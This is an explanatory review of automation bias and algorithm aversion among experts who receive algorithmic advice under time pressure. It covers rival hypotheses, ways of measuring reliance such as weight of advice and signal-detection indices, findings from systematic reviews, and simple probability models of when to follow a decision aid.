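# Automation bias and how experienced decision-makers respond to algorithmic advice under time pressure

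## What automation bias is and what theory predicts for hurried experts

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice, or to treat the lack of a warning as a sign that all is well, instead of checking the evidence. As a result, people repeat the system's mistakes. Psychologists named the bias in the 1990s, in research on airline cockpits, and others have since looked for it in medicine, public administration and the armed forces. In all of these fields, software recommends and a person decides, often someone experienced and often short of time. It is far from obvious how experience and time pressure together affect the person's response to the advice.

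Suppose a pathologist has to estimate what share of the cells in a stained tissue sample are tumour cells. Her first impression is about 30 per cent, but a program displays an estimate of 60 per cent. She has only a few seconds left to enter a figure, which is too little time to settle the matter by counting the cells. She can keep her number, take the program's, or enter something in between. These figures are invented, but Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, gave trained pathology experts this task, with an AI's estimate and a time limit on half of the images.

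Two familiar ideas about experts lead to opposite predictions. An experienced person notices at once when something is off, so she may distrust the 60. But a busy person tends to accept the most readily available answer, and the 60 is already on the screen.

### Trusting a machine too much or too little

The concept grew out of an effort to reduce human error. Investigators had traced many aviation accidents to crews, and the industry and its regulators responded by automating more of the flying. By the 1990s flight computers could fly the plane, navigate, detect faults and work out a fuel-efficient path. Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, and Kathleen Mosier, who was then working with NASA's Ames Research Center, suspected that such aids would remove some errors and create others. The term was in print by 1996, when *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*,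 by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, discussed the bias and possible countermeasures. In a later cockpit study Mosier, Skitka and colleagues defined it as the errors that result when people use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a mental shortcut that saves effort and usually works, and trusting a flight computer fits that description because the computer is right nearly all the time.

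*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on the research, distinguishes two kinds of error. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. Writers make this error every day when they overlook a wrong word because the spelling checker did not underline it. A commission error is acting on automated advice that is wrong. A crew makes this error if it shuts down a healthy engine because of a false fire warning while the engine's own instruments read normal, and so does the pathologist if she enters 60 when the true figure is 30.

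Skitka's definition of a commission error covers two different lapses. Some people never check the automated advice against other information, while others see contrary evidence and follow the advice anyway. Time pressure should make the first lapse worse, because checking takes time. Extra time may do little to prevent the second, since these people have already noticed the contradiction and discounted it. Skitka designed a series of scenario studies to distinguish these explanations by making the automated and non-automated information equally easy to see.

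Researchers have attributed automation bias to a reluctance to do demanding mental work and a belief that automated systems are inherently superior, according to Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021) in *Decision-makers’ Processing of AI Algorithmic Advice*. They also mention the suggestion that an algorithm can act as a "moral buffer", which puts some distance between officials and the consequences of their decisions. Of these causes, only the reluctance to do mental work is obviously connected to time pressure. A person who believes the system is superior will believe it however much time they have. Time pressure is probably linked to omission errors through attention, to which Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) give the central role in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. They treat automation bias as overlapping with complacency, the slack monitoring of a system that seldom fails.

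Following a machine's advice is not in itself an error. In this field, reliance means how much a person's decision follows the advice, whether the advice is right or wrong. If the program's 60 per cent is correct and the pathologist adopts it without a second look, she does exactly what she would have done in a commission error but gets the right answer. The bias therefore shows most clearly when the advice is wrong, especially in what researchers call a negative consultation, where wrong advice overturns a correct first judgement. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also raise the possibility of selective adherence, in which decision-makers accept advice because it matches what they already believed, so they appear to defer to the machine when they are following their own opinion.

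People also go wrong by refusing good advice. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) named this failing in *Algorithm Aversion*. The term means giving algorithmic advice less weight than its accuracy deserves, often after seeing the algorithm err. In their example, a driver leaves the usual route on a hunch and arrives twenty minutes late. Most drivers would shrug that off, but many would hesitate to use a satellite navigation device again if it had made the same mistake. Earlier writers had attributed such resistance to several causes, including a desire for perfect forecasts and the belief that a formula cannot learn or take proper account of the individual case. Dietvorst and colleagues say that most of these explanations rested on anecdote. Still, experts have more right than laypeople to object that a formula neglects the individual case, because experts sometimes do see something the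 formula leaves out.

Aversion to algorithmic advice can do as much harm as automation bias. In 1988 the US Navy cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, trusted their own mistaken judgement instead. The incident shows that pressure does not always make people rely on the machine, but a single case cannot establish what professionals generally do, and stress in combat involves much more than a lack of time.

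Kahn and colleagues also point out that someone who over-trusts a system cannot be averse to it at the same moment, but someone free of automation bias may be either averse to the system or using it well. A fall in automation bias under time pressure would therefore not show whether people had become more discerning or just more averse to the system.

### Fast and slow thinking

Predictions about hurried judgement usually start from dual-process theory, which divides thinking into fast, effortless intuition (System 1) and slow, effortful deliberation (System 2), which draws on a limited supply of attention. A well-known puzzle illustrates both. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. How much is the ball? Ten cents comes to mind immediately, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The correct answer is five cents. Checking is easy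 but takes a moment, and a person who skips it will answer ten cents.

In the theory's common form, people first reach an intuitive answer, then may confirm or replace it by deliberating if they have the time and make the effort. Checking one's own thinking is itself a System 2 activity, so a second demanding task interferes with it. *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking* (De Neys, 2023) explains that experimenters limit deliberation by imposing a deadline or making people memorise something while they answer. Since deliberation by definition needs time and effort, these constraints should leave more people with their intuitive answer.

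Time pressure here means a limit on how long a person may view the evidence or take to answer. It is one form of depletion, which covers any state in which less attention or effort is available for analysis, including fatigue and lost sleep. The common expectation that people rely more on intuition when they have less time comes from the standard account. De Neys disputes a central assumption of that account, that intuition cannot produce some answers.

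### When an expert's first impression deserves trust

Most people's intuitive answer to the bat-and-ball puzzle is wrong. Experts' intuitions are supposed to be better, at least in their own field, and the best-known attempt to say when they are is *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009). The two psychologists had expected to disagree. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career demonstrating errors of intuition, while Gary Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions in burning buildings. Their paper adopts Herbert Simon's definition of skilled intuition as simply recognition, in which a cue in the situation brings back a memory that contains the answer.

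By one estimate, chess masters can immediately recognise between 50,000 and 100,000 patterns. The fire commanders Klein studied seldom compared options. They thought of a single plausible course of action, imagined carrying it out, and gave the order if it seemed to work. If they found a flaw, they altered the plan, and they considered another only when they could not easily fix the first. Even this very fast kind of expertise includes a short period of deliberation, when the expert imagines carrying out the plan, and a tight enough deadline could leave no time for it.

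Kahneman and Klein set two conditions for trusting an intuition. The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, meaning stable links between what a person can observe and what happens next. The person must also have had enough chance to learn those cues, through long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback. Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions when they sense an infection in an infant before the blood test comes back positive. Picking individual shares fails the first condition, and no amount of experience makes up for that. Feedback can also be plentiful but misleading. An early twentieth-century physician often had hunches about which patients on the ward were about to develop typhoid. He confirmed them by feeling the patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, and so spread the disease he was predicting.

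An expert's confidence is no substitute for these conditions. Kahneman and Klein hold that people cannot tell from inner experience whether a judgment is a skilled intuition, a lucky guess or the product of a faulty mental shortcut, and that confidence often reflects the consistency of the information more than its quality. They also think that most professionals have "fractionated expertise", meaning that they are skilled at some of their tasks but have little skill at others that look similar. An auditor may be excellent on accounts receivable and poor at spotting fraud.

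This last idea applies directly to the pathologist, though Kahneman and Klein mention automation bias only in passing, as a reason why supervising an algorithm is difficult. She has to judge both the tissue and the program. Years of reading slides may have made her excellent at judging tissue. Whether she can sense when the program errs depends on whether its errors follow a pattern and whether anyone tells her afterwards which of its estimates were wrong. Without that feedback, her hunch that the program is performing badly today deserves no special weight, however good she is at pathology.

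Mosier (2009) argues in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world* that a pilot's skill at judging the view from the cockpit window does not carry over to electronic displays. An experienced pilot recognises when it "looks right" to begin a descent, where a novice has to calculate. But the meaning of a display depends on modes and settings that even an experienced pilot has to read and reason about. In 1992 an Airbus A320 flew into mountainous terrain near Strasbourg. The crew had apparently meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, but they were in a mode in which the same setting commands a descent of 3,300 feet per minute, and the two set-ups look very similar. Mosier argues that experience can even hurt, because it leads pilots to see what they expect to see. If so, experts may reliably notice a strange-looking runway but miss a wrong number on a display that otherwise looks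 normal.

### Why hurry alone does not settle the matter

Even if experts have good intuitions and time pressure makes people rely on intuition, it doesn't follow that a hurried expert will see through bad advice. "Intuition" could refer to at least two things that come to the pathologist quickly and without effort: her impression of the tissue and the pull of a ready-made answer. Knowing that intuition dominates under time pressure doesn't tell us which of these will have more influence.

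Dual-process theory describes the order in which mental processes run but not their content, so researchers need other grounds for predicting whether a hurried expert's first impulse will be to accept algorithmic advice or doubt it. Research on cooperation has had the same difficulty. De Neys describes two camps, both working with dual-process theory, who studied whether people share money with strangers. One held that the first impulse is selfish and that generosity takes deliberate control, which implies that hurried people will share less. The other held that the first impulse is to share and that people work out their self-interest only on reflection, which implies that hurried people will share more.

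Whether the pathologist accepts the program's figure may depend on when she sees it. If she studies the slide first, she has already formed her own impression and has to give it up to accept the advice. If the figure is on the screen from the start, she may never form an independent impression. Psychologists call the pull of an early number anchoring. Kahneman and Klein explain it through memory. Asking people whether the average German car costs more or less than $100,000 brings Mercedes and BMWs to mind, which raises their estimates of the average price. A displayed 60 per cent could similarly draw the pathologist's eye to the densest part of the tissue, and she would then feel that she had seen the 60 per cent for herself.

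The kind of time limit could matter as well. Limiting how long an expert can view a slide makes her own estimate less accurate. If she gets a good look but must then answer quickly, her estimate is unaffected, but she has less time to weigh it against the program's.

### Three rival hypotheses

Intuitive scepticism is the hypothesis that an expert's first reaction to algorithmic advice is doubt, so time pressure lowers reliance on it. The best support comes from Klein's side of the joint paper, which treats the ability to recognise an anomalous case as a mark of authentic expertise. On this view, accepting the advice takes effort. The pathologist has to ask what the program might have detected that she missed, then override her own impression, and under a deadline she will not get that far. A novice has few stored patterns that the advice could contradict, and so should feel little of this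 doubt.

The hypothesis has two weaknesses. First, people are poor at telling their sound intuitions from their faulty ones, so hurried experts who are quick to doubt might reject good advice along with bad. Second, the hypothesis explains little about omission errors. When a system gives no alert, the expert has no advice to doubt and must notice the problem unprompted.

The heuristic acceptance hypothesis holds that accepting advice is the effortless default, so hurry raises reliance even when the advice is wrong. This is the natural reading of Mosier and Skitka's original definition. Rosbach and colleagues report that theoretical frameworks in the field generally lean this way, because time pressure adds to mental load and people reduce that load by relying on the system. They also cite the theory of technology dominance, which holds that users with little experience of a task are more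 prone to over-rely. Together, these ideas suggest that an unhurried expert is safer than a novice mainly because the expert can check the advice, so an expert without time to check should lose much of that advantage. The open question is how long an expert's check takes. If a glance is enough, a deadline of several seconds may not interfere with it.

Reliability weighting is the hypothesis that people rely on advice in proportion to how accurate it is compared with their own judgement at that moment. A forerunner is the trade-off between trust in automation and self-confidence that John Lee and Neville Moray described in 1992. Under this hypothesis, time pressure affects reliance only by changing the person's unaided accuracy. If a pathologist advised by a program gets only a brief glimpse of a slide, her own estimate becomes less reliable while the program's does not, so it is sensible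 for her to move towards the program's answer. She will also adopt more of its wrong answers, because she cannot tell in advance which ones they are, but it would be unfair to call this reasonable policy a bias. If her skill is the fast recognition that Simon described and survives the glimpse, her reliance should hardly change. The hypothesis is weakest in assuming that she knows how good her own judgement is at that moment, which people are bad at knowing on Kahneman and Klein's account.

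The table shows what each hypothesis predicts when people have a time limit instead of unlimited time. It covers only advice that conflicts with a person's first impression, because advice that agrees with it gives them no reason to change their judgment.

| Hypothesis | Reliance on right advice | Reliance on wrong advice | Novices and experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intuitive scepticism | Falls, so experts lose some of the benefit | Falls, so commission errors become rarer | Experts' reliance falls; novices' changes little |
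| Heuristic acceptance | Rises | Rises, so commission errors become more common | Both groups' reliance rises; experts lose much of their advantage in catching errors |
| Reliability weighting | Rises as far as hurry harms the person's own judgement | Rises too, except where the person's own evidence is still clear | Novices rely more at any pace; experts' reliance rises only if hurry damages their skill |

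Intuitive scepticism is the easiest of these accounts to refute, since a clear rise in experts' reliance on advice under a deadline would count against it. To separate heuristic acceptance from reliability weighting, an experimenter would have to know how accurate the same people are without advice, both with and without the time limit. Acceptance is the better explanation if they rely more on the advice under time pressure even though their unaided accuracy holds steady, while weighting is better if their reliance rises only as much as that accuracy falls. The experimenter could also test advice that people know to be poor, because someone who weighs reliability should keep ignoring it however short the deadline. Counting commission errors alone cannot distinguish the two explanations, because the number could rise under either.

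## How automation bias is measured

The rate of commission errors in a study depends heavily on which decisions the researcher counts. Suppose a doctor judges 100 cases, each with two possible answers, first alone and then again after seeing a program's recommendation. The program is wrong on 20 cases. The doctor's first answer was right on 15 of those 20, but she switches to the program's wrong answer on 6 of the 15. Those six errors are 6 per cent of all her cases, but 40 per cent of the cases in which the advice could have changed a right answer to a wrong one. Published studies use the name automation bias for both kinds of rate.

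### Error rates when the advice is wrong

The simplest measure of automation bias is how often people end up wrong when the advice is wrong. Suppose a doctor receives wrong advice from a program on 20 cases and gets 11 of them wrong, or 55 per cent. If she had already answered five of those incorrectly before seeing the advice, the program did not cause those five errors. To measure the harm from the advice, researchers usually have a control group judge the same cases without it. If the control group gets 5 of the 20 wrong, or 25 per cent, the wrong advice has raised the error rate by 30 percentage points.

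In a study with a control group, nobody has to record a judgement before seeing the advice, so the advised group can work much as people do when a program is already running on their screen. But the comparison shows only the average effect of the advice. If wrong advice misled some people and prompted others to look harder and correct their own mistakes, the two effects would partly cancel out. Before-and-after comparisons of the same people have this weakness too. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), a radiography experiment, accuracy fell by 4.8 percentage points after wrong AI feedback, and by 9.6 points among students. Both figures are net changes, so they may understate how many people switched to wrong answers.

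Other studies compare decisions made with correct and incorrect advice. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (2026), clinicians were 62.5 per cent accurate when a support system suggested the correct diagnosis and 40 per cent accurate when it suggested an incorrect one. The paper calls this gap characteristic of automation bias, but the gap combines the benefit of good advice with the harm of bad advice. The incorrect suggestions lowered accuracy only if the clinicians would have scored above 40 per cent on those cases unaided.

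Researchers need to count omission errors separately, because the person has received no advice to follow. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) counted both omission and commission errors. Incorrect decision support increased omission errors by 24.5 to 33.3 per cent, depending on the condition, and 52 to 66 per cent of participants made commission errors. These figures do not show which kind of error is the bigger problem, because the first range is an increase in errors and the second is the share of participants who made them.

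### Positive and negative consultations

A negative consultation ties an error more closely to the advice, because the person's first judgement was correct. The opposite is a positive consultation, in which correct advice fixes a mistake. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) use the two together to describe calibrated reliance, which means following the system when it is right and resisting it when it is wrong. They class everything else as "no consultation". That category includes the nine cases in which the doctor rightly kept her answer, but would also include any in which she ignored advice that would have corrected her.

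Kate Goddard, who reviewed the field with Abdul Roudsari and Jeremy Wyatt in 2012 and at greater length in a thesis, considers negative consultations the clearest measure of automation bias, because a wrong final answer may repeat what the person thought before seeing the advice. For the same reason, *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) warns against inferring reliance from agreement. The doctor, for example, agrees with the program's wrong answer 11 times but adopts it only six times.

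Measured reliance also depends on the choice of denominator. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) considers only cases in which the person's first answer differs from the AI's. It defines over-reliance as the share of cases with a wrong AI answer in which the person switches to that answer, and under-reliance as the share of cases with a correct AI answer in which the person does not switch to it. With two possible answers, anyone who disagrees with a wrong recommendation must be right, so the doctor's over-reliance is 6 out of 15. With more than two, a person can switch from one wrong answer to another, which counts as over-reliance under this definition but is not a negative consultation.

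These are the rates for the doctor's 100 cases:

| What is counted | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Negative consultations, out of all cases | 6 / 100 | 6% |
| Negative consultations, out of cases with wrong advice | 6 / 20 | 30% |
| Negative consultations, out of cases with wrong advice and a right first answer | 6 / 15 | 40% |
| Final answers matching wrong advice, out of cases with wrong advice | 11 / 20 | 55% |

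The 7 per cent that Rosbach and colleagues report for their pathologists is a rate of the first kind, 38 negative consultations in 560 estimates made with the AI. They counted an estimate of the share of tumour cells as right if it fell on the same side of 25 per cent as the true figure, because one form of DNA sequencing needs at least that share. The threshold makes clinical sense, but it leaves out some large errors and counts some small ones. If a pathologist moves from a correct 30 per cent to the program's 60, her error does not count because both figures are above the threshold. If the true figure were 20, a move from 24 to 26 would count.

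### Weight of advice

When the answer is a number, people can go part of the way towards the advice. Researchers usually measure this with the weight of advice, which Nigel Harvey and Ilan Fischer introduced in 1997:

weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

If a person first estimates 30, receives advice of 50 and then answers 40, they have moved 10 of the 20 points towards the advice and score 0.5. Staying at 30 scores 0 and adopting 50 scores 1. A final answer of 20 scores −0.5 because it moves away from the advice, and 60 scores 1.5 because it overshoots it. Rosbach and colleagues report that people typically move about 30 per cent of the way to the advice. General practitioners who assessed cancer risk with an AI had a higher average, 0.54.

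The formula is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, because it would divide by zero. When the two are close, small changes produce extreme values. For example, moving from 30 to 35 after advice of 31 gives a weight of 5. Many researchers deal with such values by setting everything below 0 to 0 and everything above 1 to 1. This loses useful information in a test of intuitive scepticism, because a person who moved away from the advice gets the same score as one who ignored it.

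A normalised form keeps every value between 0 and 1:

normalised weight = |final − first| / (|final − advice| + |final − first|)

The vertical bars mean that only the size of a difference counts. A final answer of 40 again scores 0.5. A final answer of 20, which moves away from the advice, scores 10/(30 + 10), or 0.25, the same as a final answer of 35, which moves slightly towards it. If the first estimate already equals the advice, any change scores exactly 0.5, whatever its size.

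Researchers can avoid these ratios with a regression, which estimates from many cases at once how strongly final answers follow the first estimates and the advice. Rosbach and colleagues used one alongside the normalised weight. They regard regression as generally preferable, but note that the person's and the program's estimates tend to rise and fall together when both are based on the same material, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributed to the final answer.

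### Telling right advice from wrong

Signal-detection theory separates two things that an error rate mixes together, namely how well people distinguish right advice from wrong and how willing they are to accept advice at all. Researchers start from the share of right advice that people accept and the share of wrong advice that they accept. They convert each share to a z-score, its position on a standard bell curve, where 50 per cent corresponds to 0. Then:

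d′ = z(right advice accepted) − z(wrong advice accepted)

c = −½ × [z(right advice accepted) + z(wrong advice accepted)]

A d′ of 0 means people accept wrong advice as often as right advice, and higher values mean they are better at telling the two apart. A negative c means they lean towards accepting advice.

*Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) reports totals that can be used in these formulas. Its 68 participants, 59 nurses and 9 physicians, accepted 568 of 680 correct recommendations (83.5 per cent) and 374 of 748 incorrect ones (50 per cent), so d′ is about 0.98 and c about −0.49. As a group, the clinicians could tell good advice from bad to some extent, but they leaned towards accepting advice. Because this calculation pools 68 people, it describes any one of them only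 roughly.

Time pressure might make people accept more wrong advice for two reasons. They might become worse at telling it from right advice, which would lower sensitivity (d′), or more willing to accept any advice, which would lower the criterion (c). Commission errors rise in both cases, so researchers also need the acceptance rate for right advice to tell the two explanations apart.

For detection aids, such as software that marks suspicious areas on a scan, medical researchers more often report sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of real problems that the person finds, so omission errors lower it. Specificity is the share of healthy cases that the person correctly passes, so false alarms lower it. Goddard found four studies in which sensitivity rose with such software while specificity fell. Readers in those studies may simply have become more willing to call a scan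 abnormal, without getting better at spotting disease. Goddard also mentions a narrower use of "reliance" to mean trusting a system when it raises no alarm, with "compliance" meaning acting on its alarms.

### Checking, eye-tracking and stated trust

None of these measures shows whether a person who followed wrong advice had checked it. Skitka distinguishes people who never look at the contrary evidence from people who see it and discount it, and telling them apart requires a record of what they did before answering. Experimenters can log whether participants open the relevant reference or reading, and can use an eye tracker to record where they look and for how long. In research on electronic prescribing, people who spent a smaller share of their time viewing the reference information made more errors of both kinds.

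A fall in total viewing time is weak evidence of automation bias under a deadline, because everyone has less time to look at anything. The share of time that people spend on the evidence is more informative, as is whether they consulted it at all. But a person can look at a dial without taking in the reading, and an expert may verify at a glance, or from memory, what a novice has to look up. A short check could therefore reflect skill or neglect, and researchers need the accuracy of the final answer to tell which.

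Asking people how much they trust a system is much easier, but stated trust can differ from behaviour. Choudhury and colleagues asked clinicians to rate their trust in each recommendation before revealing whether it was correct. Clinicians rated incorrect recommendations about 0.8 points lower than correct ones on a seven-point scale, but still accepted half of the incorrect ones. This difference is an average over many decisions, so it doesn't show that individual clinicians recognised the errors and accepted them anyway. The experiment also didn't record what clinicians thought before they saw the AI's advice, so it can't show how many of the 374 mistakes they would have made without it.

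### Why high reliance is not yet bias

The formula for the weight of advice does not include the correct answer, so a person who adopts the advice completely scores 1 whether it is right or wrong. In *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021) asked online participants to estimate how many people were in a photograph, then let them revise their estimates after seeing advice. In the first two experiments the advice was always the true number, so greater reliance always meant greater accuracy. In the third, the researchers made half of the advice wrong by doubling the true number. Participants gave the wrong advice less weight than the correct advice, by about 0.11 when it was attributed to a crowd and by more than 0.14 when it was attributed to an algorithm.

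Researchers need to know how accurate the advice is compared with a person's own judgement before they can say that the person gives it too much weight. Formal models of advice-taking provide that benchmark.

Anchoring also makes the weight harder to interpret, because a number can influence people even when they know it is irrelevant. Someone who moves from 30 to 40 after seeing a program's 50 may trust the program or may only be anchored on the 50, and the weight is 0.5 either way. Rosbach and colleagues treat anchoring on a machine's output as a facet of automation bias, which is reasonable if the concern is the resulting error. The difference matters for explaining the error, because a warning that the program is unreliable should reduce trust but may do little about anchoring.

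Bogert and colleagues' design partly separates anchoring from beliefs about algorithms. They gave some participants a number labelled as an algorithm's estimate and others the same kind of number labelled as the average guess of 5,000 people. Anchoring should be about equally strong under either label. In the first experiment, the algorithm label raised the weight of advice by about 0.11, and that difference must come from what participants believed about algorithms. The rest of their shift toward the advice could be anchoring or a sensible response to good advice.

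### How an experiment's design affects the result

The share of wrong advice affects the results partly through arithmetic. If the doctor's program had erred on 40 cases instead of 20 and she had behaved the same way, she would have switched wrongly on 12 of 30 possible cases. Her rate out of all cases would have doubled to 12 per cent, while her rate out of possible cases would have stayed at 40 per cent. Two studies that report similar rates out of all cases may therefore have observed quite different behaviour.

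People also respond to how often a system fails. Choudhury and colleagues made 11 of 21 recommendations wrong and told the clinicians after each one whether it had been correct. A mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), began with ten correct suggestions to establish the system's credibility, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. Radiologists who have just seen ten correct suggestions have less reason for caution than clinicians who see an error in about every other case. Goddard's review found more errors of complacency with systems that were highly but not perfectly reliable. An experiment with frequent errors may therefore underestimate how readily people follow a dependable tool when it occasionally fails. Researchers have a practical reason to use frequent errors, since a program that errs once in 100 cases would give each participant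 hardly any chances to show the bias.

Researchers can measure switching only if participants record a judgement before they see the advice, as *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out. But people who have already given an answer may be reluctant to change it. Goddard describes a study in which physicians stayed strongly anchored to the diagnoses they had made before consulting the software. Two-step experiments may therefore find less automation bias than occurs in workplaces where the advice is on the screen from the start.

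People who judge the same case twice often contradict themselves, so a second judgement may also differ from the first for reasons unrelated to the advice. Suppose the doctor would change one in ten of her right answers on a second look without any advice. On average, she would then switch to a wrong answer in 1.5 of the 15 cases where she was right at first and the program was wrong. That is a quarter of the six errors attributed to the program. The risk is greater when time passes between the judgements, as in the pathology experiment, where the interval was two weeks. A comparison group that judges every case twice without advice would show how many answers change anyway. Goddard notes that the studies reporting negative consultations lacked such controls.

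Random variation particularly distorts the normalised weight, because the formula counts movement in either direction as reliance. A pathologist who ignores the program might first estimate 30, receive advice of 50, and then be equally likely to estimate 27 or 33. Her ordinary weights are −0.15 and 0.15, which correctly average 0, but her normalised weights are 0.12 and 0.15. If a time limit makes her more erratic, so that her second estimate is either 24 or 36, the average normalised weight rises from 0.13 to 0.24. She then appears to rely more on the program under time pressure, although she still ignores it. The distortion is worse when the advice is close to the first estimate. With advice of 34, the original scatter of three points produces an average of about 0.53.

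Time limits also leave some decisions unmade. In Choudhury and colleagues' experiment, one of the two sets of cases had a 45-second limit, and 50 decisions in that set went unrecorded. The researchers counted them as rejections, so the clinicians' rejection rate for correct recommendations in the timed set was 17.6 per cent. Without the unrecorded decisions, it was 10.8 per cent. Someone who compared timed and untimed answers without noticing this rule could mistake unfinished decisions for scepticism.

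### What the systematic reviews found

The best-known pooled estimate of automation bias comes from Goddard's review, which began with 13,821 papers and kept 74. Only four of these, all in health care, were similar enough to combine. Participants who received wrong advice made errors in 231 of 427 decisions (54 per cent), compared with 172 of 407 (42 per cent) in the control groups. Across the four studies, wrong advice made an error about 26 per cent more likely (pooled risk ratio 1.26, 95 per cent confidence interval 1.11 to 1.44). This calculation is Goddard's, although Rosbach and colleagues attribute the figure to a later review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera.

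The estimate is based on narrow evidence. All four studies date from between 1995 and 2009, and three of them were about reading electrocardiograms. The fourth compared how well nurses found medication errors in computer-generated and handwritten orders. The cases were difficult and the control groups also made many errors, so most of the errors that followed wrong advice would probably have happened without it.

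Goddard also found four studies that reported negative consultations in 6 to 11 per cent of cases. In the study with the lowest rate, by Friedman and colleagues in 1999, 12 per cent of cases were positive consultations, so using the system led to twice as many corrected diagnoses as new errors. Rosbach and colleagues found a similar rate of 7 per cent, which they take as a sign that the bias is robust across medical fields. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because each rate depends on how often the system erred and how often its users were right to begin with.

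Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, reviewed 40 studies selected from 890 papers. Only six of the studies were in health care. The studies differed widely in how they reported automation bias, and few had tested it statistically against a control condition. Lyell and Coiera found the bias in single tasks, typically diagnostic ones in which the advice was laborious to check, although specialists in human factors (the study of how people work with machines) had mostly held that it occurs only when people do several tasks at once. If this finding is right, time pressure should do the most harm where checking takes longest.

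Measures have since become somewhat more specific. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* reports that accuracy is still the most common measure in research on AI-assisted decisions, but it found 13 studies that measured over-reliance separately and eight that measured under-reliance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that the size and persistence of automation bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result. Such variation would limit the usefulness of a single pooled rate even if every study measured the bias the same way.

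The choice of participants also seems to matter. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without, though its breakdown of the nine adds up to ten. Five of the studies with evidence recruited online crowd workers for tasks in which they had no stake or knowledge, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies without evidence tested experts on tasks that fitted their work. Other studies of this kind did find the bias, but their evidence was much weaker. Expertise may explain the difference, but the experts also had familiar tasks and more reason to take care. The survey adds that crowd workers try to complete as many tasks as possible, so many participants may have been hurrying even when the study put them under no time pressure.

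## Formal models of taking advice when time or attention is short

Whether a person under time pressure should rely more on a machine depends on how often each is right, and time pressure usually changes only the person's accuracy.

### Who is right when they disagree

Suppose a question has two possible answers, such as whether a scan shows a tumour. A system is right 75 per cent of the time, an expert with enough time is right 80 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, one of them must be right. Only the system is right in 0.75 × 0.20 = 15 per cent of all cases, and only the expert is right in 0.80 × 0.25 = 20 per cent. The system is therefore right in 15 of every 35 disagreements, or 43 per cent, so the expert should keep her answer.

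Now suppose hurry cuts her accuracy to 65 per cent. The system alone is right in about 26 per cent of cases and she alone in about 16 per cent, so the system wins 62 per cent of disagreements and she should switch. If s is the system's accuracy and h is hers, the general formula is:

P(system right, given a disagreement) = s(1 − h) / [s(1 − h) + h(1 − s)]

The result is above one half whenever s is greater than h, so she should side with whichever of them is right more often. That rule treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. If missing a tumour is much worse than a false alarm, she may sensibly accept a warning that is probably wrong.

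The hurried expert who follows this rule raises her accuracy from 65 to 75 per cent, the best she can do if she knows only the two averages. She still looks badly biased by the usual measures, because she gives up her answer whenever she is right and the system is wrong. She therefore makes every possible negative consultation, and these come to 16 per cent of all cases, well above the 6 to 11 per cent in Goddard's review.

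Often she will know more than that. For example, hurry may leave half of the cases as clear to her as before, so that she is still right on 80 per cent of them, and reduce her to guessing on the rest. Her average accuracy is still 65 per cent, but if she keeps her own answer on the clear cases and takes the system's on the others, she will be right 77.5 per cent of the time. This works only if she can tell which cases are clear, and Kahneman and Klein give reasons to doubt that people can.

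Independence is a strong assumption, because a blurred image can mislead both the expert and the system. If their average accuracies stay the same, correlated errors do not change which of them is more likely to be right when they disagree, but they make agreement weaker evidence that both are right. When the unhurried expert and the system agree, they are right 92 per cent of the time if their errors are independent. If both are wrong in 13 per cent of cases, instead of the 5 per cent that independence implies, that figure drops to 84 per cent.

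Averages can also mislead when some cases are hard for everyone. The system's 75 per cent accuracy might average 95 per cent on clear images and 55 per cent on difficult ones. A hurried expert who is right on 60 per cent of the difficult images should keep her own answer on those, although comparing her 60 per cent with the system's average would lead her to switch. She should also avoid counting shared evidence twice, as radiologists do when they ignore the overlap between their own information and an AI's.

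### When considering the advice takes time

The benchmark assumes that considering advice takes no time or effort. Lehner, Mullin and Cohen (2013) drop that assumption in *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?*, an analysis written with the expert systems of an earlier era in mind. In their example, a program is right 70 per cent of the time and a person working alone 60 per cent. The person thinks about each recommendation and accepts half of them, but cannot tell good advice from bad. Considering a recommendation leaves her less time to solve the problem herself, so her accuracy falls to 40 per cent when she rejects one. Overall she is right 55 per cent of the time, less often than if she had always ignored the program or always followed it.

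Some ability to tell good advice from bad helps. If she accepts 70 per cent of the right advice and 30 per cent of the wrong, she reaches 66 per cent, which beats working alone but not automatic acceptance. She does better still if she predicts, before reading the advice, whether she can solve the problem herself. If she predicts correctly 70 per cent of the time, and the prediction takes no time, she and the program together reach 74 per cent. In this example, a quick and fairly accurate sense of her own competence therefore helps her more than a moderate ability to judge the advice.

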